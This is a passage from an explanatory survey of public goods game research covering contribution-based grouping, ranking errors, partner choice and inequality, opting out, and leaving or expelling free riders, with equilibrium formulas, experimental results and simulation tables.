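The same reasoning gives the number of free riders for any game. Let *N* be the number of players, *n* the group size, *m* the MPCR and *z* the number of free riders, with *z* smaller than *n*. Of the *N* − *z* contributors, *N* − *n* are in groups without free riders and get back *mn* for each token they gave. The other *n* − *z* are in the last group and get back *m*(*n* − *z*). A contributor who switched to free-riding would keep each token and get *m*(*n* − *z* − 1) on top. Contributors therefore have no reason to switch if

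$$m\,\frac{n(N-n)+(n-z)^2}{N-z} \;\ge\; 1 + m(n-z-1)$$

Dividing by *m* and moving the last term to the left gives the condition 1/*m* ≤ *f*(*z*), where

$$f(z)=\frac{n(N-n)+(n-z)^2}{N-z}-(n-z-1)=\frac{N+z(N-n-1)}{N-z}$$

A free rider who started to contribute would leave *z* − 1 free riders behind, and doesn't gain from this if *f*(*z* − 1) ≤ 1/*m*. The number of free riders in equilibrium is therefore the *z* for which

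$$f(z-1)\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\;\le\; f(z)$$

For 12 players in groups of four, *f* is 1 with no free riders, 1.73 with one, 2.6 with two and 3.67 with three. An MPCR of 0.5 makes 1/*m* equal to 2, which lies between 1.73 and 2.6, so there are two free riders. At an MPCR of 0.3 there are three. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues solve the inequalities for *z* directly and get the same numbers. Since *f*(0) is always 1 and 1/*m* is larger than 1, there is at least one free rider.

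With 30 players in groups of ten, an MPCR of 0.5 results in two free riders. A multiplier of 2 makes the MPCR 0.2 and results in either five or six free riders, because 1/*m* equals *f*(5) and the sixth player earns the same by contributing or free riding.

The equilibrium disappears if the return is so low that contributors would want to switch to free riding even with *n* − 1 free riders. For 12 players in groups of four, this happens when the MPCR is below 0.273, equivalent to a multiplier below 1.09. With more groups, this limit gets closer to a multiplier of 1.

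It is also an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing. If nobody else contributes, a player who gives 20 tokens gets 8 back, whichever group they join. In the example, though, three contributors are enough to make contributing worthwhile. If two players contribute everything and nine contribute nothing, the twelfth player earns 24 tokens by contributing everything. Free-riding would earn this player 23.2 tokens on average, because ten free riders would compete for the two remaining places in the top group.

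In the example with two free riders, contributors earn 28.8 and free riders earn 36. The assortment is only 0.2, below the 0.5 that contributors need to earn more. But the assortment condition compares the average earnings of the two types, while an equilibrium depends on what one player would gain by switching. Players who copied whoever earned more would end up with nearly the same number of free riders, since a third free rider would earn less than the contributors.

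### Large groups and large pools

Adding more groups of the same size hardly changes the number of free riders. With an MPCR of 0.4 and groups of four, there are three free riders among eight players, two among 12 and two among 120, so their share of the population falls almost to zero. The effect of putting the same 120 players into larger groups depends on the return.

| Group size | Number of groups | Free riders if *r* = 1.6 | Free riders if MPCR = 0.4 |
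| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| 40 | 3 | 28 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 | 46 | 3 |

Larger groups barely change the share of free riders if the MPCR is fixed, but they raise it substantially if the multiplier is fixed, partly because each contributor gets back less and partly because the players are divided into fewer groups. If the number of players grows so that there are always three groups, the share of free riders at a multiplier of 1.6 rises from 17 percent in groups of four to 23 percent in groups of ten and then stays just below 24 percent. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues prove that the share settles at a constant, so most players should contribute however large the groups become.

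However, contributing becomes riskier. A contributor in a group of four with two free riders earns 16 tokens instead of 32. With a multiplier of 1.6, a contributor in a group of 40 with 28 free riders earns 9.6, and this happens to 12 of the 92 contributors.

### What players did

Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues tested the rule with 96 students at George Mason University. In each session, 12 students played 80 rounds in groups of four, with 100 tokens each per round. After every round, players saw a ranked list of all 12 contributions, split into the three groups. The MPCR was 0.5 in half the sessions and 0.3 in the other half.

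| | Predicted, MPCR 0.5 | Observed | Predicted, MPCR 0.3 | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean contribution | 83.3 | 83.8 | 75 | 70.1 |
| Gave everything | 83.3% | 76.0% | 75% | 44.8% |
| Gave nothing | 16.7% | 7.1% | 25% | 10.9% |

Average contributions were close to the prediction from the second round onwards and did not decline over the 80 rounds. The experiment had no control sessions with random groups, but in the ordinary game contributions usually fall within ten rounds. Because players could give only whole tokens, the game also had a few equilibria in which they give between one and seven tokens out of 100, but no session settled at such a low level.

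The theory predicts averages better than individual choices. The number of free riders was less than half what it predicts, and partial contributions made up the difference. At an MPCR of 0.3, 44 percent of all choices were partial contributions, which a player who cares only about money should never make. In one session, only 19 percent of contributions were full.

Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues suggest that players were hedging. At an MPCR of 0.5, a contributor who ends up in the last group with two free riders gets all 100 tokens back. At 0.3, the contributor shares the last group with three free riders and gets back only 30. The gain from coordinating on the better equilibrium is also smaller at 0.3, so players had less reason to be careful.

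Most players switched between giving everything and giving nothing, with no clear pattern, even though the totals stayed steady. This makes the sorting rule fairer over many rounds than in any single round, because the same player is sometimes the free rider and sometimes the unlucky contributor.

### Imprecise rankings

An organiser who ranks players has to observe everyone's contribution, and in practice will make mistakes. Nax, Murphy and Helbing (2014), in *Stability and welfare of 'merit-based' group-matching mechanisms in voluntary contribution games*, study rankings that range from random to perfectly accurate, and find two thresholds of accuracy. Below the first, universal free-riding is the only equilibrium. Between the two, equilibria with high contributions exist, but a population in which players occasionally make random changes will spend almost all its time free-riding. Above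 the second, such a population stays at high contributions in the long run.

*Contribution-Based Grouping under Noise* (2017), a later study of the same problem, adds a random error to each contribution before the ranking. It shows that the accuracy needed for a high-contribution equilibrium falls as the MPCR rises and increases with group size relative to the pool. With a fixed multiplier, enlarging the groups within a given pool therefore raises the required accuracy both by lowering the MPCR and by making each group a larger share of the pool. Neither effect occurs if the MPCR stays constant and the pool grows in proportion to the groups.

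In the study's simulations, a moderate level of error in ranking players left contributions at an intermediate level when players had to give everything or nothing, but reduced them to almost nothing when players could choose the amount. This is probably because errors hide small reductions in what a player gives. With a perfect ranking, a contributor who keeps back one token is sure to end up in the last group, but if the organiser misjudges contributions by several tokens, keeping back one token hardly affects the contributor's rank.

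People coped with errors better than this would suggest. In a laboratory experiment in Zurich, 192 participants played in sessions of 16, in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.5 and 20 coins per round. The computer either added errors with a standard deviation of 0, 1.7 or 4.5 coins to the contributions before ranking them, or grouped players at random. Contributions declined in the usual way under random grouping but stayed close to the predicted high level in the other conditions. Even errors of 4.5 coins would put a given free rider ahead of a given full contributor less than once in a thousand comparisons. In shorter online sessions with much larger errors, contributions stayed at an intermediate level, although universal free-riding is the only equilibrium there.

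### Equality among equal players

Grouping players by contribution leads players with identical endowments to earn different amounts. In the earlier example with 12 players, eight earn 32 tokens, two free riders earn 36 and two unlucky contributors earn 16. The unlucky contributors would have done better if everyone had kept their tokens, because each player would then have earned 20.

Whether the resulting inequality is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to the worst-off player. *Contribution-Based Grouping under Noise* represents that weight with a number that is zero for someone who cares only about total earnings and grows without limit as concern shifts to the poorest. With 16 players, groups of four and a multiplier of 1.6, high contributions are preferable for any value below 10.3, so only someone concerned almost exclusively with the worst off would prefer everyone to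 free-ride. Nax and colleagues find that welfare is usually highest when the ranking is just accurate enough to keep high contributions stable, because more accuracy increases inequality without raising total earnings.

In the Zurich experiment, earnings rose and became more equal as the ranking became more accurate, contrary to this trade-off. The theory compares accurate grouping with a population in which nobody contributes and everybody earns the same. But people in random groups do contribute for a while, and those who contribute earn less than the free riders in their group. Sorting makes earnings more equal than they are in these random groups.

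### Letting players rank one another

Players can also do the sorting themselves. In Page, Putterman and Unel's *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments* (2005), 16 people per session played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 10 experimental dollars each per round and an MPCR of 0.4. Every three rounds, players saw the average past contribution of each of the other 15 and could rank them as future partners. The computer then formed new groups of people who had ranked one another favorably. The first ranking cost 25 cents and each further one 5 cents, so a player who ranked all 15 separately paid 95 cents.

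The experiment had four versions with 64 people each. In one, players could punish someone by paying 25 cents to reduce that person's earnings by a dollar. In another, they could both regroup and punish.

| | Average contribution (of 10) | Average earnings | Share of maximum earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed groups | 3.8 | 12.3 | 77% |
| Regrouping | 7.0 | 14.1 | 88% |
| Punishment | 7.1 | 12.9 | 81% |
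| Both | 8.1 | 13.8 | 86% |

Regrouping and punishment raised contributions by about the same amount, but regrouping cost much less. With contributions of 7.1, players would have earned about 14.3 dollars per round if nobody had punished. Punishment reduced this by 1.4 dollars per round, more than half of the gain from the additional contributions, while regrouping cost about 10 cents per round. In the working paper, Page and colleagues report that earnings increased significantly only when players could regroup, with or without punishment.

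The earlier a group formed, the more it contributed, as contribution-based grouping would predict. Players in the last group had a weaker incentive to improve than under the rule of Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues, where a player can reach the top group by contributing everything once. In this experiment, players saw each other's average contributions over all past rounds, so someone who gave nothing for nine rounds and everything in the next three would have an average of only 2.5 and would still look like a poor partner.

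Behaviour at the end of the game helps to separate players who contribute out of goodwill from those who do so for money. After the last regrouping, at the end of round 18, a good record no longer brought any benefit. A player who cares only about money should therefore imitate the cooperators in the middle of the game and stop contributing by the last round. Page and colleagues compared the middle and last periods and concluded that most players were conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, and that a minority were trying to maximise their earnings. Sorting works for both types because it places conditional cooperators with others who contribute and gives the earnings-maximisers a reason to behave like them.

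In Coricelli and colleagues' experiment, mutual choice did worse than one-sided choice, probably because many matches failed. In Page and colleagues' experiment, the rankings covered everyone in the session, so the computer could always look for the best available combination.

The rules were also favorable in other ways. Nobody could enter a group just by choosing it, so free riders couldn't chase contributors from group to group, as they did in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment. Groups always had four members, so popular ones couldn't merge or grow to the point where the return per head fell. Everyone always had a group, unlike players who are voted out of theirs.

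Letting players sort themselves may be no better than having the researcher sort them. In a meta-analysis that accompanies their survey, Guido and colleagues find no difference in cooperation between the two methods. They also find that contributors are no more likely to end up with like-minded partners when players choose their own groups. The experiments differ in many other ways, such as how much players knew about one another, so one method could still work better under particular conditions. But the results suggest that players benefit from having cooperative partners rather than from having chosen them.

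### When some players have more to give

So far, all the players have had the same endowment. If endowments differ, a ranking by the amount given also sorts people by wealth. A player who contributes all 25 of their tokens ranks below one who contributes 26 out of 75, although the second player keeps almost two thirds of theirs.

Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues note that their equilibrium survives if some players have smaller endowments, as long as these players don't outnumber the equilibrium's free riders, whose places they can take. But if all endowments differ and players can contribute any amount, universal free-riding is the only equilibrium, as *Contribution-Based Grouping under Noise* explains. Two contributors can no longer be tied in equilibrium, because the richer one could secure a better group by giving slightly more. If the members of a group are giving all they have, the richest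 member can give slightly less without losing their place.

High contributions become possible again if players must give everything or nothing. The poorest players, just enough to fill one group, then keep their tokens, and everyone else contributes. Nobody earns less than if no one had contributed, but only those who started with more tokens earn more. In an example with 16 players, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, doubled from about 0.09 to 0.18.

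In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) had 336 people play two-person public goods games for 24 rounds in pools of eight. Each player had an endowment of 75 or 25 units and a contribution multiplier of 1.7 or 1.3, and every pool had two players of each of the four resulting types. In half of the pools, the computer assigned partners so that everyone met each type equally often. In the other half, players ranked the four types every round, and the computer matched people whose preferences agreed as closely as possible. Players knew a partner's type but had no record of what that person had given before.

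The next table shows how much a player earns in one round if both partners contribute everything.

| Player | With rich, productive partner | With rich, less productive partner | With poor, productive partner | With poor, less productive partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich, productive | 127.5 | 112.5 | 85 | 80 |
| Rich, less productive | 112.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 65 |
| Poor, productive | 85 | 70 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
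| Poor, less productive | 80 | 65 | 37.5 | 32.5 |

Everyone does best with a rich and productive partner. A rich and productive player who cooperates fully with a poor and less productive one ends up with only 5 units more than their endowment, compared with 52.5 more with a partner of their own type. A rich but less productive player would earn less by cooperating fully with either type of poor partner than by keeping all 75 units.

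Rich and productive partners received 65 percent of first choices. These players paired with each other in 73 percent of rounds, and their pairs lasted 9.7 rounds on average, compared with 1.4 rounds for pairs that combined the most and least advantaged types. Poor and less productive players named their own type as their first choice in only 17 percent of rounds, but they paired with each other in 67 percent because nobody else wanted to play with them.

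Over the 24 rounds, players who weren't both rich and productive asked for rich, productive partners less and less often and for partners of their own type more often. This shift developed only after the pools had separated, so it may not reflect a preference for similar people. Stallen and colleagues suggest that players were trying to avoid rejection.

Contributions fell over time when the computer assigned partners, but showed no clear decline overall when players could choose. Players who could choose gave an average of 61 percent of their endowment. Their contributions rose over time in the five pools recruited online and fell in the 16 pools from Leiden University. Players gave about 14 percentage points more when they got the type of partner they wanted. They gave 71 percent of their endowment to a pot shared with a rich and productive partner, compared with 51 percent to one shared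 with a poor and less productive partner.

Inequality increased much more than cooperation did. The Gini coefficient was 0.25 for the players' endowments, 0.24 for earnings with assigned partners, and 0.44 for earnings with chosen partners. Partner choice raised the share of all earnings that went to rich and productive players from 34 to 52 percent, and lowered the share that went to poor and less productive players from 20 to 9 percent. The poorest type also earned less in absolute terms, so the increase in cooperation didn't make up for the loss of their richer partners.

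Partner choice sustained cooperation in this experiment, but total earnings did not differ credibly between the two conditions. Each contribution produced the same value whoever the partner was, so pairing the rich with the rich only moved earnings from one player to another. The total could rise only through higher contributions, and contributions 10 percentage points higher throughout would have added only about 60 units to average earnings of roughly 1,560.

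Players might rely less on wealth if they could see what others had contributed. Stallen and colleagues expect that a record of past behavior would show how far generosity can make up for having little to give. The payoffs limit how far it can, because a poor and less productive player who contributes everything adds only 16.25 units to a partner's earnings, while a rich and productive player who contributes only a third of their endowment adds 21.25.

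## Leaving a group with free riders in it

Leaving a group does not require an organiser who ranks contributions or a record of past contributions, so it works even among strangers. Players can sit the game out or move to another group.

### Sitting out

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, modelled a game that people may decline. In each round, *n* random members of a large population receive an invitation. Contributors and free riders accept. Non-participants always decline and collect a fixed income, which is more than each member of a group of free riders earns but less than each member of a group of contributors earns. Players can't recognise one another or react to who else received an invitation. If only one person accepts, there is no game and that person gets the fixed income too.

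Non-participants make the groups smaller while the multiplier *r* stays the same. Contributing pays in a group that ends up with fewer than *r* members. Players don't know in advance how many will take part, so the average over all possible group sizes decides whether contributing pays. If a share *z* of the population sits out, contributors earn more than free riders when

$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{1-z^n}{1-z} > 1+(r-1)\,z^{n-1}$$

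The left side is the average return on a player's own contribution. The last term corrects for rounds with only one participant. The table gives the share of players that has to sit out if *r* is 3.

| Players invited | Share who must sit out | Other participants a player then meets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 29% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 89% | 2.2 |
| 40 | 94% | 2.2 |

If the multiplier is fixed, contributing is profitable when a participant meets about two others, however many people the organiser invited. Some models lower the multiplier whenever somebody leaves, to keep the MPCR constant. Wardil and Amaral (2018) point out in *Cooperation in public goods games* that the incentive to free-ride then remains at every group size.

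The three strategies replace one another in a cycle. When most people contribute, free riders earn the most. When free riders are common, people earn more by sitting out than by playing. When most people sit out, the groups are small and contributors again do best on average. This last step is another case of Simpson's paradox, since free riders still earn more than contributors within any one group.

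Hauert and colleagues found that these cycles continue indefinitely if *r* is above 2. If *r* is lower, contributors lose money on their own tokens even in pairs, and the population mostly sits out, with brief bursts of contributing. The option to sit out therefore prevents permanent free-riding, but averaged over a cycle, all three types earn exactly the fixed income they would get by always sitting out.

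Contributors do better when players sit on a grid and play with their neighbours. When players could opt out for a fixed income equal to one contribution, contributors survived at any multiplier above 2, compared with about 3.9 when everyone had to play. At low multipliers, though, the average player earned less than the fixed income.

EvoLudo's web page *Volunteering in Public Goods games* reports that Semmann and colleagues confirmed the cycles in an experiment in 2003. The cycles can end in finite populations where players only copy one another, because a strategy that dies out by chance never returns. In *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods Game*, Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024) simulated 8,192 players who copied one another with some randomness. With groups of four and a multiplier just below 3, the population took about 25,000 steps on average to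 settle on one strategy. With groups of eight and 16, cycles also occurred at higher multipliers, but the population settled sooner. In a smaller population with groups of eight and a multiplier of about 3, contributors, free riders and non-participants were almost equally likely to take over.

Other assumptions change the outcome. In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025), players copy only members of their own subpopulation, and cooperation can be stable unless one strategy dominates a subpopulation from the start. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* adds punishment and competition between groups. In that model, voluntary participation increased cooperation only in relatively large groups and for a limited range of fixed incomes. Song (2026) questions the usual assumption that non-participants don't affect the public good. For example, someone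 who stays out of a river clean-up may keep polluting the river.

Groups can also shrink because unforeseen circumstances keep players away. The formula above still applies, because it doesn't depend on why people are absent. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out* (2018), Wardil and Amaral modelled this case with a group that plays repeatedly with a fixed multiplier. Each member has the same probability of staying for the next round, whether they contribute or not, and those who leave don't return. The game ends after a maximum number of rounds or when fewer than two players remain.

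Free riders do better at first, and contributors do better once the group has fewer than *r* members. According to Wardil and Amaral's approximation for a large population, contributors do better overall if *r* exceeds the average size of the group over the whole game. The game ends after a few rounds if members leave quickly, and the group is still large at the end if they hardly ever leave. With a starting group of ten and at most ten rounds, contributors do best when each member has about a 77 percent chance of staying. The next table shows the multiplier they need at the most favorable probability of staying.

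| Starting size | Best probability of staying | Multiplier needed | Multiplier divided by starting size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 86% | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 77% | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 72% | 6.8 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 66% | 11.7 | 0.29 |

A larger starting group needs a higher multiplier, but the multiplier rises less than proportionally with group size. Wardil and Amaral note that free riders, given the choice, would have no reason to leave, since taking part always benefits them. Random leaving therefore helps contributors partly by removing free riders who would rather stay.

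### Walking out together

Members of a lasting group can also sit out to penalize free riding. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) models a group in which the same people meet every round and choose whether to contribute, free-ride or sit out, depending on what the group did in the previous round. The most successful strategies keep contributing as long as everyone does. After somebody free-rides, all members sit out one round and take part without contributing in another, in either order, and then start contributing again.

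Suppose the income from sitting out is negligible. A player who free rides once gains *c*(1 − *r*/*n*) and then loses *c*(*r* − 1) in each of the next two rounds. Free-riding doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires

$$r \ge \frac{3n}{2n+1}$$

With a walkout, the required multiplier is 1.33 in a group of four and 1.46 in a group of 20, and it never exceeds 1.5. If players can't sit out and instead free-ride for one round in response, the required multiplier is 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1.6 in a group of four and 1.90 in a group of 20. The walkout is therefore one of the few forms of leaving that should work in large groups even with a fixed multiplier.

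Chen and colleagues simulated groups of three with a multiplier below 2, so players always got back less from their own contribution than they put in, even when only two members took part. Players cooperated about 94 percent of the time, compared with less than 40 percent when each game was a single round. Cooperation remained high even when up to 90 percent of attempts to sit out failed. A generous income from sitting out reduced cooperation, because players preferred it to the risk of contributing and because it made sitting out a milder penalty for free riders.

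### Leaving one partner for another

Conditional dissociation sends players back to a pool of people looking for partners. Segismundo Izquierdo, Luis Izquierdo and Fernando Vega-Redondo analysed it for pairs in 2010. According to *How Group Cohesion Promotes the Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Game* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2019), work of this kind finds that contributors who immediately leave free riders succeed if players live long enough.

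Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors’ intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, give the exact conditions. Every player either always contributes or always free rides. Pairs split up after one round unless both partners contributed, and pairs of contributors stay together for τ rounds on average. Contributors and free riders can then coexist if

$$\tau > \frac{1}{(r-1)^2}$$

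With a multiplier of 1.5, contributors persist only if pairs of them last more than four rounds. If the pairs last five rounds, the population settles at 75 percent contributors, provided it starts with more than 25 percent. If they last 20, it settles at 96 percent and needs only 4 percent at the start.

Leaving has this effect because it keeps contributors together. In a population of 75 contributors and 25 free riders, random matching would give about 28 pairs of contributors, 19 mixed pairs and three pairs of free riders. With conditional dissociation there are about 31, 13 and six. A contributor's partner then contributes 83 percent of the time, and a free rider's partner 50 percent. The difference between the two, the assortment, is one third, which is exactly what contributors need in pairs at this multiplier.

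Free riders don't disappear, because once they are rare, an abandoned free rider soon finds another contributor. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* describes the same mix of free riders and contributors in pairs. Křivan and Cressman cite experiments in which people seldom left a partner who had cooperated, which fits the intuition behind the rule.

These models can't show one drawback of leaving, because their players never respond to a free rider by withholding cooperation. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which players can either leave or withhold. In each round, a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the partner a benefit *b*. Some pairs also split up by chance, and players know nothing about a new partner's past.

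If everyone contributes from the first round, a free rider can take the benefit, leave and do the same to the next partner, so contributing from the start cannot be an equilibrium for all players. One solution is for new partners to withhold contributions at first, so that a player who leaves has to go without them for a while. Suppose that *b* is 3, a pair has an 80 percent chance of surviving each round, and players contribute from the second round onwards. Contributors then earn an average of 1.6 per round, compared with 2 if they contributed immediately.

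Leaving a rare free rider punishes it much less than staying and no longer contributing. In this population, the free rider earns 1.33 per round if its partners leave, because it can always find a new partner to exploit, but only 0.48 if they stay and stop contributing.

When free riders are common, leaving becomes the stronger response. Contributors settle into lasting pairs, and free riders mostly meet other free riders among the people looking for partners. Leaving also makes it easier for cooperation to start. In a population where nobody cooperates, players who free ride and then leave earn as much as everyone else, so they can become common by chance. A newcomer can then start contributing in the second round if their partner stays, taking this as a sign that the partner is willing to cooperate.

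Graser and colleagues simulated benefits from 1 to 6 and survival probabilities up to 95 percent. Cooperation was never lower with the option to leave, and averaged 42 percent higher across these values, though the exact figure depends on the range they chose. Their result applies to pairs. Withholding cooperation is a less useful way to discipline free riders in larger groups, so the option to leave should weaken discipline less there.

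### Leaving a larger group

Křivan and Cressman extended their model to groups of up to ten. If one member leaves, the whole group dissolves and its members join new groups at random. Groups that nobody wants to leave last five rounds on average. For each group size, they tried every rule about which mixtures of contributors and free riders stay together, and looked for the lowest multiplier at which contributors could survive. The table shows that multiplier, the MPCR it gives, and the assortment that contributors need there.

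| Group size | Lowest *r* | MPCR | Assortment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2.88 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 4.72 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

At the lowest multiplier, contributors and free riders earn the same, so the last column is also the assortment that leaving produces. This assortment falls quickly as groups grow. With a fixed multiplier of 3, contributors can survive in groups of up to six, but not in groups of seven, where the lowest multiplier is 3.34. With the MPCR fixed at 0.5, they can survive at every size from four to ten, because the assortment they need also falls as groups grow. The multiplier of 1.6 in the standard four-player laboratory game is too low for contributors to survive.

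These are the most favorable cases, and the rules behind them are not very plausible. In pairs and in groups of three or four, the best rule dissolves every mixed group and keeps together groups of only contributors or only free riders. Free riders who stay together are not looking for new partners, so contributors are more likely to find one another. But a free rider has nothing to gain from a group of free riders. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, the free riders who did best left such groups immediately and stayed in groups with at least one contributor.

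If only groups without free riders stay together, contributors in groups of four need a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 2. Contributors need 2.88 if groups tolerate one free rider and 3.11 if groups tolerate two. The strictest rule also leads to the most contributors where they survive. But at any multiplier where the more tolerant rules work at all, contributors can spread from a smaller initial share of the population under those rules, because they can stay in mixed groups instead of searching for one without free riders.

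The larger the group, the longer it has to last for dissolving every mixed group to be the best rule. Undisturbed groups of four have to last at least five rounds, groups of five 17 rounds, and groups of six 50. For groups of ten, one of the two best rules dissolves only groups with one, two or three contributors, so a group with four contributors and six free riders stays together. Kurokawa (2023), in *Disbandment rules that most facilitate the evolution of cooperation*, confirmed that the number of rounds required increases greatly with group size, and considers dissolving every mixed group unlikely to help species with large groups, such as humans. Contributors spread most easily from low numbers if they are tolerant of free riders when the benefit of cooperation is large relative to its cost, and intolerant when it is small.

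When one member leaves a group, the whole group may break up, as some bands do, or the others may stay together, as companies usually do. Qu and colleagues compared the two cases in a population of 200, with groups of five and a fixed multiplier of 3. Players differed in how many free riders they would tolerate before leaving. In one version, all members had to look for new partners once anyone left. In the other, the remaining members stayed together and recruited replacements.

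Free riders took over when the average lifespan was 20 rounds, and contributors took over when it was 1,000, whether or not the remaining members stayed together after someone left. Staying together made the most difference at 200 rounds, when more than half the population contributed, compared with about 30 percent if the remaining members didn't stay together. Contributors who tolerate no free riders leave mixed groups, so the members who stay behind are mostly free riders. When those members stay together, they take in only a few newcomers, so the contributors who left are more likely to be matched with one another.

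When contributors won, most of them tolerated no free riders. But contributors who tolerated one free rider usually spread first. At the start, half the population free rode, so a group with four contributors and one free rider was much easier to find than a group of five contributors. The strictest players gained the advantage only after the more tolerant ones had become common.

### When one mistake ends the group

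The players in these models always do what they intend, but real contributors sometimes forget or misjudge. Suppose each member of a group of *n* contributors mistakenly gives nothing in 1 percent of rounds, and one mistake ends the group. A round passes without a mistake with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, so the group lasts 1/(1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>) rounds on average. The table compares this average with those under two more lenient rules. Members leave only if at least two people give nothing in the same round under the first rule, and after two rounds in a row with at least one mistake each under the second.

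| Group size | Leave after one mistake | Tolerate one mistake per round | Leave after two bad rounds in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25 rounds | 1,689 rounds | 669 rounds |
| 20 | 5.5 rounds | 59 rounds | 36 rounds |
| 40 | 3 rounds | 16 rounds | 12 rounds |

A group of four can be strict because it lasts about as long as it must for cooperation to be worthwhile, but a group of 40 breaks up almost as soon as it forms. Mistakes would also disrupt the walkouts that Chen and colleagues studied. If the group loses two rounds for every mistake, a group of four loses about 7 percent of its rounds, a group of 20 about 27 percent and a group of 40 about 40 percent.

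If members tolerate one free rider, however, a player who never contributes can stay permanently and earn a full contribution more than each other member in every round. With contributions of 20 tokens and a multiplier of 3, each contributor loses 15 tokens per round to this player in a group of four, but only 3 in a group of 20 and 1.5 in a group of 40. With the MPCR fixed at 0.4, the loss is 8 tokens at any group size. If members instead leave only after two bad rounds in a row, a steady free rider gets two profitable rounds out of each group instead of one, and a player who free rides every other round never drives anyone away.

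Qu, Kurokawa and Han (2021), in *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion*, simulated two kinds of patience in groups of five with a multiplier of 3, where the group dissolved if one member left. Social cohesion meant extra tolerance of free riders, and task cohesion meant willingness to overlook a bad round after a good one. Cooperation declined steadily as social cohesion increased. At maximum social cohesion, only about 10 percent of players contributed, because players hardly ever left.

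Task cohesion had the opposite effect. Cooperation changed little when players overlooked a bad round less than half of the time, but it rose substantially when they did so more often, and was highest when they always did. The benefit was greater when mistakes were frequent. This second chance protects only groups that have cooperated before, whereas extra tolerance also protects groups that never have.

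In both cases, the most successful contributors tolerated one free rider, unlike in the 2019 model. Strict players did badly here because players could change their strategy without breaking up their group. Those who tolerated one free rider settled into a group sooner, earned more than the population average and attracted imitators. Qu and colleagues did not vary the group size, but the calculation above suggests that a second chance would help large groups much less, since a group of 40 has at least one mistake in a third of its rounds.

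Whether strict contributors find a suitable group also depends partly on chance. Suppose 5 percent of the people looking for a group are free riders, and contributors leave any group that contains one. The next table shows the combined effect of this search and of mistakes.

| Group size | Chance that a new group has no free riders | Rounds such a group lasts | Share of rounds contributors spend in such groups |
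| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 86% | 25 | 99% |
| 20 | 38% | 5.5 | 77% |
| 40 | 14% | 3 | 32% |

The share of free riders would often be higher in the pool than in the population, because contributors in successful groups are not in the pool. If half of the pool were free riders, a contributor would have to try eight groups of four on average to find one without free riders. With groups of 20, the average would be more than 500,000.

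### Free riders who follow

In models with a pool, players join their next group at random, so free riders can't seek out contributors. In Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, players could choose which group to move to, and free riders followed the contributors, so leaving gave contributors only temporary relief.

Contributors can earn more than a free rider who follows them from group to group if the free rider takes long enough to find them. Suppose that the contributors move away after every round in which the free rider takes part. Until the free rider finds them again, each contributor gains *c*(*r* − 1) per round and the free rider gains nothing. In the round they share, the free rider earns *c* more than each contributor. Contributors therefore earn more overall than the free rider if they get more than 1/(*r* − 1) rounds to themselves for every round they share.

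They need about 1.7 rounds at a multiplier of 1.6 and half a round at a multiplier of 3, whatever the size of the group. If the MPCR is 0.4, a group of 20 has a multiplier of 8, so they need only a seventh of a round. Pursuit by free riders is therefore most harmful when they find the new groups quickly and the multiplier is low.

Distance can slow free riders who follow contributors. In Athena Aktipis's 2004 walk-away model, players live on a grid, and contributors who meet a free rider move in a random direction. They need to remember only the last encounter and need no information about other places. Qu and colleagues' 2019 paper lists the model among those in which the option to leave promotes cooperation. In other grid models, players move towards places with higher payoffs. Such a rule also lets free riders move towards contributors, as they did in the laboratory.

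The number of potential partners also matters. In 2016, Wubs and colleagues compared partner switching with direct reciprocity and punishment in two-player games. Switching produced less cooperation than the other two in small populations, but more in large ones. Qu and colleagues studied groups and also found more contributors in larger populations. A contributor is less likely to meet the same free rider again in a larger population, but more likely to find some free rider in the next group if groups are larger.

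Leaving is free in most of these models. In pairs, a small cost of leaving increases cooperation, because other players leave free riders more often, so free riders pay it more often. Qu and colleagues suspect that it may reduce cooperation in larger groups, because the contributors who succeed there tolerate the fewest free riders and may have to pay many times before they find a group they want to stay in.

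## Refusing and expelling free riders

Contributors who leave a group have to search for another one, while the free rider can stay with whoever remains or follow them. If the group can exclude people, the contributors stay together and the free rider has to leave or is never admitted. To refuse a candidate, a group needs some record of what the candidate did elsewhere, but to expel a member, the others only need to have seen that member's contributions.

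### What the others gain

Suppose that everyone in a group contributes an amount *c* except for one free rider. The pot is worth *rc*(*n* − 1), and each of the *n* members gets an equal share. If the contributors expel the free rider and the multiplier stays the same, *n* − 1 people share the same pot and get *rc* each. Every contributor therefore gains

$$rc-\frac{rc(n-1)}{n}=\frac{rc}{n}$$

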